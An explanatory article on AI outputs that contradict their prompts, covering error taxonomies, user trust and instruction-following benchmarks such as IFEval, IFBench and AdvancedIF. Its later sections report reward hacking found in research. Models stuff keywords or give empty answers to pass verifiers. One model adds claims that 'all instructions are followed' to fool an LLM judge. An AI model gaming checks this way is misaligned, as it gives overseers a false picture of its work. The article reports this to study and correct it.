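# Prompt contradiction: how AI outputs fail to match instructions, how the failures are measured, and what they do to user trust

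## What counts as contradicting the prompt

A prompt contradiction is an output from an AI system that conflicts with something the user explicitly asked for in the prompt. In a stock example, a user types "Write a birthday card for my niece" and gets back "Happy anniversary, Mom and Dad!" The message is fluent and would suit another occasion, but it is for the wrong event and the wrong people. The user can see this without looking anything up.

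The systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A prompt is the text that a user gives such a model. It often contains both an instruction ("summarise this") and some material to work on. Xu, Hu and colleagues point out in *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting model errors, that people do not always keep the two apart. Many applications also add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, usually from the developer, and precedes the user's messages. A shop's chatbot might have one that requires formal English and forbids talk of competitors. Customers normally do not see the system prompt, so a reply that seems to go against a customer's request may be following an instruction from the shop.

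A model's initial training teaches it only to continue text, not to follow instructions. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model at this stage as a completion machine. Given the birthday request, it might carry on in the user's voice and add that the niece turns nine on Saturday. Developers address this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on many pairs of an instruction and a suitable response. Instruction following, the ability to produce an output that satisfies the prompt, comes largely from this later training, and models have it in varying degrees.

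### Names for the failure

The label "prompt contradiction" appears in explainers for general readers. The example of the niece's card comes from TechTarget's *What are AI hallucinations and why are they a problem?*, which lists four types of "hallucination", the popular word for plausible-looking AI errors: sentence contradiction, prompt contradiction, factual contradiction, and irrelevant or random output. *AI hallucinations* (Gülen, 2025), a glossary entry on the technology site Dataconomy, lists the same four but describes prompt contradiction more loosely, as output that departs from what the user intended. This description is harder to apply because anyone can compare an output with the words of a prompt, but judging it against the user's intention often requires guesswork.

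Huang and colleagues sort errors more carefully, by what the output conflicts with. Factuality hallucinations conflict with the world, while faithfulness hallucinations conflict with the user's input or with the output itself. One subtype of faithfulness hallucination, instruction inconsistency, is nearly the same as prompt contradiction. In their example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. They count only "unintentional" departures from non-malicious instructions, and exclude deviations that serve safety guidelines. The safety exclusion is easier to apply than the requirement that a departure be unintentional, because it is hard to know what "unintentional" means for software and nobody can test for it by reading the output.

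Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) draw the line differently in another survey, *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*. Their category closest to prompt contradiction is input-conflicting hallucination, where "input" means both the user's instruction and the material supplied with it. An output that breaks the instruction always falls into this category, but so does one that follows the instruction and misstates the material. Their main example is of the second kind. A user asks for a summary of a few lines about playing basketball with a friend named Hill, and the summary calls the friend Lucas. They grant that the reply has the form of a suitable summary.

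The word "context" has different meanings in the two surveys, which can mislead anyone reading them together. Huang and colleagues use "context inconsistency" for a conflict with a supplied document, while Zhang and colleagues use "context-conflicting" for a conflict with the model's own earlier text.

| The output conflicts with | TechTarget | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
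|---|---|---|---|---|
| the instruction | prompt contradiction | instruction inconsistency | input-conflicting | instruction inconsistency |
| a supplied document | no separate type | context inconsistency | input-conflicting | input context inconsistency |
| itself | sentence contradiction | logical inconsistency | context-conflicting | internal inconsistency |
| the facts | factual contradiction | factuality hallucination | fact-conflicting | fact contradiction or fact fabrication |

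Xu and colleagues further divide instruction inconsistency into two types. In a task type inconsistency, the model does a different kind of task from the one the user set, such as answering a question instead of translating it. In a task requirement inconsistency, it does the right kind of task but misses a requirement of format, length, subject or tone. The anniversary message would be the second type, since the model wrote a greeting but got the subject wrong.

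The boundaries between these categories are unclear, even to specialists. To build a test set, Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to plant errors of specified types in correct answers. Two of the researchers then judged separately whether each error fitted its type and met some further criteria, and they agreed about 81% of the time. That figure covers all eleven types in the scheme, most of which have nothing to do with instructions, but errors from ordinary use are unlikely to be easier to sort than errors planted to fit a type.

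Sources also disagree about whether a broken instruction is a hallucination at all. The University of Hong Kong's business school counts it as one, under the heading of "faithful hallucination", and includes omitted requirements and formatting errors. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a more recent survey, keeps Huang's term "instruction inconsistency". But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reserves the word "hallucination" for overconfident, plausible falsehoods, and Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, restrict it to factually wrong statements. Willison, in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate it?*, quotes the writer Mike Caulfield's complaint that the term has become "nearly worthless", and adds that people now apply it to any mistake a model makes.

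The distinction matters because so much research is labelled as being about hallucination. Under the definition that Ryser and colleagues use, the Paris reply is not a hallucination, because it is true. Their findings about users' trust are therefore evidence about false statements, and applying them to broken instructions requires a further argument. Zhang and colleagues observe that recent work concentrates on conflicts with fact, and their own survey does too, so the same caution applies widely.

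### One request, four constraints

Real prompts often ask for several things at once. Suppose a user pastes in the data sheet for a bicycle lamp and writes:

> Write a summary of this product in exactly three sentences, in a formal tone, without the word "innovative", for readers new to the product.

This request, which can serve as a running example, sets a task, the summary, and four constraints. A constraint is a requirement in a prompt that can be checked separately, so an output can meet some constraints and break others. For example, a summary of four excellent, formal sentences that any newcomer could follow, without the word "innovative", meets three of the constraints but breaks the one on the number of sentences.

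A short program can check two of the four by counting the sentences and searching for the banned word. Such programs already exist for many countable requirements. The programmer must first make sure that the full stop in "approx. 400 lumens" doesn't count as the end of a sentence, and decide whether "innovation" is close enough to "innovative" to fail. (On the literal wording, it is not.) After that, the program will give the same result for the same text every time.

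A person or another model has to judge whether the summary meets the constraints on tone and audience. A program could look for crude signs of informality, such as contractions and exclamation marks, but a text can avoid all of those and still read like an advertisement. Whether a newcomer could follow the summary depends on what newcomers know, and two sensible editors might disagree about whether "lumens" needs an explanation. All four constraints are explicit, but only two are precise. Breaking an imprecise constraint is still a prompt contradiction, though people may reasonably disagree about whether it has happened.

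### Neighbouring failures

A true output can still contradict the prompt, as the Paris reply did and as four accurate sentences about the lamp would. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a false output that follows the prompt. A user asks for the name of the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, and the model answers Queen Urraca of Castile. The correct answer is Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. This is a factual error because the model gave a name, as the user asked, but the name was wrong.

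The word "explicitly" in the definition separates prompt contradiction from factual error in most cases. Every false answer in a sense goes against the prompt, because anyone who asks a question wants the correct answer, so a definition that included unstated wishes would cover all factual errors. The two failures still overlap when the prompt states a condition and the false answer violates it. TechTarget illustrates factual contradiction with a request for three cities in the United States, answered with New York, London and Toronto. That list is geographically wrong and also fails to supply what the prompt specified. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the prompt asks for a person's birthday and tells the model to respond with just a date if it knows. The model gave three wrong dates in three attempts, and arguably each one also disregarded the "if".

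Self-contradiction is easier to distinguish from prompt contradiction because a reader can find it without seeing the prompt. TechTarget's example is a landscape description in which the grass is green in the first sentence and brown in the last. Every sentence has four words, as the prompt asked, so the output contradicts itself while still following the prompt.

A reader can find a contradiction of a supplied document only by checking the document. Huang and colleagues describe a text that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and a summary of it that places the source in the mountain ranges. Similarly, a lamp summary could meet all four constraints but give the battery life as nineteen hours when the data sheet says nine. The distinction between contradicting the document and contradicting the instructions is less clear than the others, because "summarise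 this" surely means "report what it contains". The two failures are still worth separating because they require different checks. A reader can find a fourth sentence by counting, but has to compare the summary with the data sheet to find a wrong battery life.

The word "explicitly" matters most when a request is vague. Suppose the user had asked only for "something short about the lamp", hoping for a slogan, and received a sixty-word paragraph. The user may well be annoyed, but sixty words is a reasonable reading of "short", so the output doesn't contradict the prompt. Zhang and colleagues write that a conflict with the instruction typically reflects a misunderstanding of what the user intended. That explanation fits the Paris reply better than it fits a summary one sentence too long, because "exactly three" is hard to misunderstand.

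An open refusal also leaves the user without the thing requested, and refusals are themselves a source of dissatisfaction. Zhang and colleagues list them separately from hallucination, as "under-informativeness". In their example, a user asks a model to introduce the most popular language-processing task of 2022, and the model apologises and suggests a search engine. The user knows immediately that the work is not done, whereas a prompt contradiction looks like finished work until somebody checks it. If a model dropped one of the lamp constraints without saying so and delivered the rest, that would be a contradiction, whatever the reason for the omission. Automatic checks do not distinguish refusals from contradictions very well. A one-sentence apology fails the sentence count just as a four-sentence summary does, and it passes the test for "innovative".

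### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the observable act of using or accepting a system's output, as when a user puts the lamp summary straight into a catalogue without counting the sentences. Trust is a user's willingness to depend on the system, given what they expect of its behaviour. The two often go together, but Lee and See (2004) separate them in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people deal with machines such as autopilots. On their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust then shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a copywriter with a deadline in ten minutes may use a summary from a model they do not trust.

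It is easy to confuse reliance with trust. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne twice for the same figure, writing once that 66% of employees "rely on" LLM outputs without verifying them and once that they "trust" outputs without checking. A researcher could observe only the reliance.

The most influential definition of trust comes from research on people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. This definition treats trust as an intention, whereas Lee and See treat it as an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, reconciles the two by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived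 risk. Someone with the same opinion of a model in both cases might let it write a niece's birthday card unsupervised, but not a safety notice.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. A model that always wrote four sentences when asked for three would also be predictable, and a user might learn to ask for two in order to get three.

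They name three reasons one party finds another trustworthy. Ability is the other's skill in a particular domain, so a person can trust a colleague to analyze data but not to deal with customers. Benevolence is the belief that the other wishes one well regardless of profit; their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without reward. Integrity is the belief that the other holds to principles one finds acceptable, and the evidence for it includes whether the other's actions match their words.

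A broken instruction most obviously affects how users judge a model's ability. If it can't keep to three sentences, they may doubt that it can do other things. The failure may also affect how they judge its integrity when a summary is introduced as three sentences long but runs to four. Benevolence is harder to apply, because Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties the truster sees as acting with volition, and users may or may not see a chatbot that way. Some may instead judge the goodwill of the company behind it. Lee and See avoid this problem by grouping the information that supports trust in automation under purpose, process and performance, none of which requires the machine to have goodwill.

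Losing trust in a system does not always harm the user. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and they treat both too much and too little trust as faults. If a model often miscounts sentences, a user who stops accepting its counts without checking them has better calibrated trust than before.

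## Checking outputs with programs

A verifier is a short program that checks whether an output meets a constraint, for example by counting the sentences in the lamp summary. Researchers combine many verifiers into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring method. Running such a benchmark on a model estimates how often it breaks countable instructions, but not how often it makes other errors, such as stating the wrong battery life.

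Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, the benchmark on which most later work builds, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They considered human grading slow, expensive and not reproducible. Grading with a language model is cheaper, but the model may be wrong. They therefore kept only requirements that a simple program can check, which excluded instructions such as "write with a funny tone".

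### One check from start to finish

A check begins with a constraint type, a template with gaps. IFEval has 25 types. One is "Answer with at least / around / at most {N} sentences", and others cover required and forbidden words, the language of the response, capital letters, closing phrases and the absence of commas. The test designer fills in the gaps, perhaps choosing "at most" and setting N to three, and adds the result to a task: "Write a summary of this product. Answer with at most three sentences." The verifier splits the model's response into sentences, counts them, and returns "true" if there are three or fewer. The lamp request used "exactly three", which IFEval's sentence type does not include, but a programmer could add it by changing one comparison.

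To produce their 541 prompts, Zhou and colleagues first attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each basic task. Random choice produces some impossible combinations, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words, so they used a language model to find illogical prompts and removed them. They also had a model rephrase the prompts, because otherwise a high score might show only that the tested model handles one wording well. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

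### Four scores from the same outputs

The simplest way to score a response is to run the verifier on the text exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues call this strict scoring, and it fails some responses that a person would accept. If the prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type stop the text from matching.

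Loose scoring deals with such cases by also testing cleaned-up versions of the response. The program removes the asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line (often "Hope it helps."), or any combination of these. Including the original, there are eight versions, and the response passes if any of them meets the constraint.

Each kind of scoring can produce two pass rates, making four scores in total. The task-level pass rate is the share of prompts for which the output meets every constraint, and the constraint-level pass rate is the share of all individual constraints that the outputs meet. Zhou and colleagues call these prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. The table applies the four scores to four invented outputs.

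| Task and constraints | Output | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp summary: exactly three sentences; no "innovative" | Three suitable sentences, under a first line that reads "Sure, here is your summary." | fail, pass | pass, pass |
| Packing list: exactly five bullet points; all lowercase | Six bullet points, all lowercase | fail, pass | pass, pass |
| Recipe: at least 200 words; a title in double angle brackets | A recipe of 150 words with the right kind of title | fail, pass | fail, pass |
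| Birthday message: no commas | A message without commas | pass | pass |

Under strict scoring, only the birthday message meets all its constraints, so the task-level pass rate is 25% (1 of 4). The constraint-level pass rate is 57% (4 of 7). Under loose scoring, these rates rise to 75% (3 of 4) and 86% (6 of 7).

The lamp summary's improved result is fair, since a user could delete the greeting. The packing list's pass is false, because the list passes only after the program deletes the last line, which happened to be the surplus bullet point. Zhou and colleagues warn about such false passes and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

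An "IFEval score" can therefore mean several things if the type of score isn't specified. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of all four rates, which for the invented outputs would be 61%. The four rates are closer together in real results. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in November 2023, it scored 76.9% (task-level) and 83.6% (constraint-level) under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. PaLM 2 S, tested that August, scored 43.1% and 55.8% under strict scoring, and 47.0% and 59.1% under loose scoring. Someone who needs a finished text will usually care most about the task-level rate. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 broke at least one constraint in 23% of the prompts.

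### How IFEval stopped separating models

By July 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some small ones with only two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scores this high can saturate a benchmark, meaning that it no longer separates good models from one another. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning that they had learned its 25 constraint types without learning to follow precise instructions in general. Their suspicion was reasonable because developers were training on those types. The makers of Nemotron-4 340B, for example, generated training data by attaching constraints from IFEval's list to artificial tasks.

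To test the idea, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts. They took the tasks from unreleased parts of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so that models could not have trained on them. People checked that each constraint suited its task. The new types range from fairly natural constraints, such as keeping the word count within a given range, to artificial ones, such as using only words whose lengths are prime numbers or beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

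Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, got 82.4% on IFEval but only 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models of the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints, so this drop does not by itself prove overfitting. A model that had never seen IFEval might also do worse on prime-length words. One of their training experiments gives clearer evidence. They trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but changed the numbers. For instance, the model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored below a model trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. What a model learns from training on a constraint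 therefore depends partly on the numbers it has seen.

IFBench scores then rose within a year. On May 11, 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute where most of the IFBench team works, published results from the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 77.1% and GPT-5.5 with 75.9%. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku all scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 was close to the top of the evaluator's general ranking. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis said in the post that instruction following overlaps little with the coding and tool use that most laboratories concentrate on, so work on those skills rarely improves it. According to the post, IFBench had not saturated.

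Five weeks later, on June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its general index "due to saturation", because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. This is surprising, since the Claude models had just scored between 24 and 29 points below Grok 4.20 on the test. Still, the top of the table has hardly changed since. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' live leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, had Grok 4.3 (Medium) first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Artificial Analysis runs a 294-prompt version of the test five times per model and reports the task-level pass rate under loose scoring. Even with this more forgiving scoring, the best model on the list broke at least one constraint in about one prompt in six.

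### Training with verifiers

Developers can also use verifiers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several outputs for a prompt, and a verifier scores each one. The training algorithm then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues trained several small models this way, with 16 outputs per prompt and, in most experiments, 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench.

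A version of Tülu 3 8B improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The IFBench gain is more interesting because the model's training included none of that test's constraint types. Its pass rate rose from 7% to 48% on constraints about the choice and order of words, but only from 45% to 53% on IFBench's counting constraints. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with fewer, even though IFBench never sets more than two at once.

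Pyatkin and colleagues also compared this reinforcement learning method with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, using the same prompts and starting model for both. Reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%, but on IFBench they scored 30.6% and 29.3%. Nearly all of reinforcement learning's advantage in this comparison was on constraint types that the model had practised.

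### Constraints on part of a document

IFEval and IFBench apply every check to the whole response, but people often want different things from different parts of a document. The lamp's user might ask for a product page with only the opening summary limited to exactly three sentences. In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) examined 1,232 prompt templates from open-source applications. Of the 606 that specified a structured format, 68% placed at least one requirement inside another, such as a rule for one field of a form.

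A verifier that searches the whole response can pass an output that breaks a rule about one section. Mao and Chen give the example of a financial report whose "Highlights" subsection must mention "YoY" (year over year). A search of the full text succeeds if "YoY" appears anywhere, even if the model never wrote a Highlights subsection.

A benchmark released in July 2026 has 600 prompts and 35 constraint types. Each checker finds the relevant part of the response before testing it. One prompt asks for a news brief as a JSON object, a format that labels each piece of data. The object must contain a headline of at most 60 characters that includes "report" and "policy", and a list of three bullet points of at most 15 words each. The checker reads the response as JSON, extracts the headline, then searches it for the two words and counts its characters. If it cannot find a part, every constraint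 inside that part fails too.

The prompts divide equally among four depths. At depth 0 the constraints apply to the response as a whole, and at depth 3 they sit inside three layers of structure. Mao and Chen tested seven models, and these are the strict task-level pass rates of four of them:

| Depth | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 52.0% |
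| 1 | 49.3% | 42.0% | 38.0% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 28.0% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 2.7% |

Every model lost at least 36 points at the first layer. Mao and Chen suggest this is because models have mostly trained on unnested constraints, which is plausible. But the deeper prompts also contain more constraints, so there are more chances to fail, and the strict checker may cause part of the drop. If a model writes "Here is your brief:" above a valid JSON object, a program that reads the whole response as JSON will reject it, and every constraint inside the object fails too.

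Gemini 3 Flash's results show how much this rule matters. Its overall constraint-level pass rate was 24.1%, lower than its task-level rate of 33.2%, because when it failed, it tended to get the outer structure wrong and so lost credit for everything inside. DeepSeek-R1 had the more usual pattern. It met 37.7% of constraints but passed only 15.5% of tasks, often producing the right structure but getting a detail wrong.

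Exact counts caused many of the remaining failures. Across the seven models, the hardest type of instruction was an exact number of characters, with a pass rate of 53.5%, followed by an exact number of words, with 67.3%. GPT-5.5 had pass rates of 90.1% and 96.7% on these.

In October 2026, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite result in *LIFT*. Most of the 784 tasks in their benchmark require a document that follows an outline, with separate constraints for each section. Others have no outline, and their constraints apply to the entire text. In one outlined task, the history section of an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times, although the German word is "Turnier". The process that generated the tasks doesn't check whether a task's constraints contradict one another.

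Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models, and most of the strongest did better when constraints applied to sections. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the tasks with outlines and 0.71 on those without. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88 and 0.65, and Kimi K3 scored 0.95 and 0.84. The small GPT-5 nano did worse with outlines, scoring 0.59, than without them, scoring 0.71.

The two benchmarks are less contradictory than they seem. LIFT gives partial credit for each constraint, whereas the table above counts only fully correct responses. LIFT's sections are also ordinary headings, which are easier to produce than lists inside labelled fields inside a JSON object. And a constraint on a whole document can be harder to meet than the same constraint on one section, since a model has to keep writing in German, for example, from beginning to end. The lamp's user probably takes little risk in asking for a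 three-sentence opening section, but a programmer who needs three layers of exact structure should check the output.

### Where verifiers go wrong

Verifiers accept some invalid outputs and reject some valid ones. Strict scoring rejected the bold postscript, which was valid, and loose scoring prevents such errors only for variations that its designers anticipated. Test designers can avoid some wrongful rejections by stating the verifier's conventions in the prompt. One of IFEval's paragraph constraints requires the model to separate paragraphs with a line of three asterisks, because the program splits the text there. A response with three ordinary paragraphs separated by blank lines breaks that instruction, but it would satisfy nearly anyone who asked for "three paragraphs".

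Verifiers can also make the opposite mistake and pass useless outputs. This has become the more serious mistake because developers now train models to satisfy verifiers. Pyatkin and colleagues show an output from a model trained too long on verifiers alone. The prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also requires at least 972 words, certain keywords, five uses of the word "interview" and six highlighted passages. The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and did not attempt the problem.

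This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a higher reward without getting better at what the designers wanted. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training lowered their Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of chat responses, from 33.5 to 21.3. They then changed the reward for outputs that passed the verifier, adding a bonus if a second model, trained to predict people's preferences, also rated them highly and a penalty if it did not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped from 44.6% to 30%, losing most of what it had gained from training.

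*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) looked for the same problem in models that people use. The researchers gave leading models the IFBench prompts with and without the added constraints. Three language models then rated from 1 to 10 how well each output answered the underlying request. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request without a constraint. When the prompt also required the response to include exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The verifier passed this output, but its quality rating was 2.00.

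Adding a constraint lowered quality for every model in that comparison, and quality fell furthest for the models that met the most constraints. A lower rating is not always a sign of hacking, because some constraints rule out a good answer. Nobody can write a good one-sentence summary in which every word begins with the next letter of the alphabet, for example, but a proper explanation can easily include five numbers. The result also makes the IFBench rankings harder to interpret, because a lower-scoring model may sometimes have broken the constraint to give a useful answer.

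To see what training contributes, Yoon and colleagues used the verifier-only method of Pyatkin and colleagues to train small models, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in five configurations. The average task-level pass rate on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with declines in all five configurations. Quality dropped by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where training had turned a fail into a pass, and by 1.26 points even on prompts the model had passed before training. One prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, the model passed with a short, adequate explanation, but after training it answered only "config".

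They propose a correction called CALIF. A good output should satisfy the constraints and also be a likely answer to the request. In the notation of probability:

p(output | request, constraints) ∝ p(constraints | output, request) × p(output | request)

The verifier stands in for the first factor on the right, and training with only the verifier leaves out the second. A copy of the model from before training can estimate the second factor by calculating the probability of each word of an output when given only the request. Simply rewarding high probability doesn't work, however, because repetitive text is very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on the smallest model, outputs became more than three times as long, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

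CALIF instead rewards outputs whose probability falls in a middle range. Before training, the model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and one without them, and the probabilities of these two answers set the lower and upper limits. An output that meets at least one constraint earns the verifier's reward plus a small bonus if its probability is within the limits, only the verifier's reward if it is below them, and nothing if it is above them.

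With this method, average quality was 4.59, slightly higher than before training, and the pass rate rose from 27.0% to 34.6%. CALIF prevented the loss of quality, but it improved constraint following less than half as much as verifier-only training did. Some of the extra improvement from verifier-only training came from answers like "config". On three other instruction-following benchmarks, which grade outputs against rubrics, the models improved on 40 of 45 measures with CALIF, compared with 14 of 45 after verifier-only training. Nobody has shown that CALIF works as well on the largest models.

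Goldstein and colleagues tried including the substance of the task in the reward. Most of the reward in LIFT's training tasks depends on constraints that include what each section should discuss, so a bare list of keywords earns almost nothing. They compared training on these tasks with training on the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues had released, using the same 7-billion-parameter model. With the older constraints, the median response length fell from 114 words to 18, while the reward reached its maximum. The model trained on LIFT's tasks did not collapse in this way, but its IFBench score rose only from 27.0% to 27.8%, compared with 43.0% after training on the older constraints. No simple program can check whether a section discusses the right subject, so Goldstein and colleagues used another language model, whose judgements matched those of human graders with an F1 score of 0.73,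 where 1 would mean no false passes and no wrongful rejections.

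## Grading what a program cannot check

Constraints on tone and audience, like those in the lamp request, need a human grader or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output). So do most instructions about persona ("answer as a tour guide") and scope ("discuss only the battery"). Researchers usually start with a rubric, a list of yes/no criteria in ordinary language. The grader judges each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score.

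### Splitting a request into questions

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for written instructions. Before that, graders often gave each response a single mark, for instance from 1 to 5. A mark of 3 does not show which instruction the model broke, and graders tend to disagree about responses that follow only part of the prompt.

InFoBench has 500 prompts and 2,250 yes/no questions for grading the responses. One prompt asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include whether each review is just one sentence long and whether the summary captures the overall sentiment. Questions carry no partial credit, so one overlong review out of ten makes the answer to the length question "no".

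The score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR):

DRFR = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the number of criteria for prompt i, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if the response to prompt i meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The DRFR is the same as the constraint-level pass rate. Suppose a model meets six of the eight hotel-review criteria and all three criteria for a simpler prompt about a guest questionnaire. Its DRFR is 9/11, or 82%, while its task-level pass rate is 50%. Prompts with more criteria count for more in the DRFR.

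Three specialists graded responses from five models, using both yes/no questions and marks from 1 to 5. They agreed with one another more on the yes/no questions, especially for the harder prompts. Qin and colleagues also found that human experts were the most accurate graders but slow and expensive, while crowd workers were cheaper but less accurate. They used GPT-4 to grade the full benchmark because it was accurate, fast and cheap. Splitting a request into yes/no questions does not clarify vague words, though. One of the easier prompts is for a "helpful" questionnaire, and the researchers concede that people struggle to agree on what that means.

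### A rubric for the lamp summary

Suppose a model answers the lamp request like this:

> This bicycle lamp produces 400 lumens and attaches to the handlebars without tools. Its IPX6 housing and StVZO beam make it suitable for commuting in any weather. You'll love the battery, which runs for nine hours on one charge!

| Criterion | Grader | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text a summary of the product? | judge | yes | It covers the lamp's main features. |
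| Does it have exactly three sentences? | program | yes | It has three. |
| Does it avoid the word "innovative"? | program | yes | The word does not appear. |
| Is the tone formal throughout? | judge | no | "You'll love" and the exclamation mark are informal. |
| Could a reader new to the product follow it? | judge | no | It does not explain "IPX6" or "StVZO". |

The response meets three of the five criteria, so it scores 60% at the constraint level and fails at the task level. The verdict on the last criterion is debatable, because a reader "new to the product" might be new to bicycle lamps or only to this one. The rubric's writer could instead require the text to explain every technical term. Graders would agree more easily on that criterion, but a summary could meet it and still confuse a beginner.

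### AdvancedIF

In many benchmarks, a language model writes the prompts, the rubrics or both. For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) paid human experts to write both. The team, most of whom work at Meta, collected 1,645 conversations through the data company Surge. For the longer ones, an expert chatted with a model for several turns and then wrote a final instruction. The same expert wrote a rubric of up to 20 criteria for grading the response, and other people reviewed the rubric.

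The experts avoided prompts that test factual knowledge, so a low score mostly reflects broken instructions rather than false statements. They also kept only prompts on which a model had failed. The scores are therefore about difficult requests, and everyday failure rates are probably lower. These are the task-level pass rates of three models in November 2025, with reasoning switched on:

| Where the instructions are | Conversations | Criteria per conversation | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
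|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one complex request | 402 | 7.4 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| Across earlier turns | 736 | 6.1 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| In a system prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% |
| Average of the three | | | 77.9% | 74.7% | 63.8% |

The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, received the conversation, the response and the whole rubric, and answered every question at once. To test how well such judges can replace human graders, He and colleagues had human annotators grade a separate set of responses criterion by criterion. o3-mini's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.723, which is about as good as the judge in the LIFT benchmark but not very good. GPT-5's 77.9% is the share of responses that o3-mini passed, and human graders might have passed noticeably more or fewer.

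### Rubrics as a training reward

He and colleagues then used rubrics to train Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's open models. Experts could not write a rubric for every training prompt, so the team first trained a copy of the model to write them. They trained another copy as the judge, first on about 5,000 examples of human grading, then with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, where it was rewarded for matching the human verdicts. This raised the judge's F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728, level with o3-mini. The team then trained the main model on the prompts, with a reward of 1 when the judge found that a response met every criterion and 0 otherwise.

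With the all-or-nothing reward, the model's average on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The test was graded by o3-mini, which was not the judge used in training, so the gain does not come only from learning to satisfy that judge. A reward with partial credit for each criterion produced a lower average, 53.6%. With partial credit, the model did better on instructions from earlier turns (64.4%, against 56.4% with the all-or-nothing reward) but much worse on single complex requests (49.8%, against 66.4%), where the untrained model had scored 60.7%. The team reports an average of 55.7% for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the three scores behind it average 52.8%.

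Reward hacking occurs in training with judges as well as with verifiers. Early in training, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into passing them. In one example, the task was to write an invitation to a child's fourth birthday party in the voice of a friendly dragon, with only five exclamation marks. A model trained against the unimproved judge wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation marks, and then rewrote the whole invitation several times, all in the same response.

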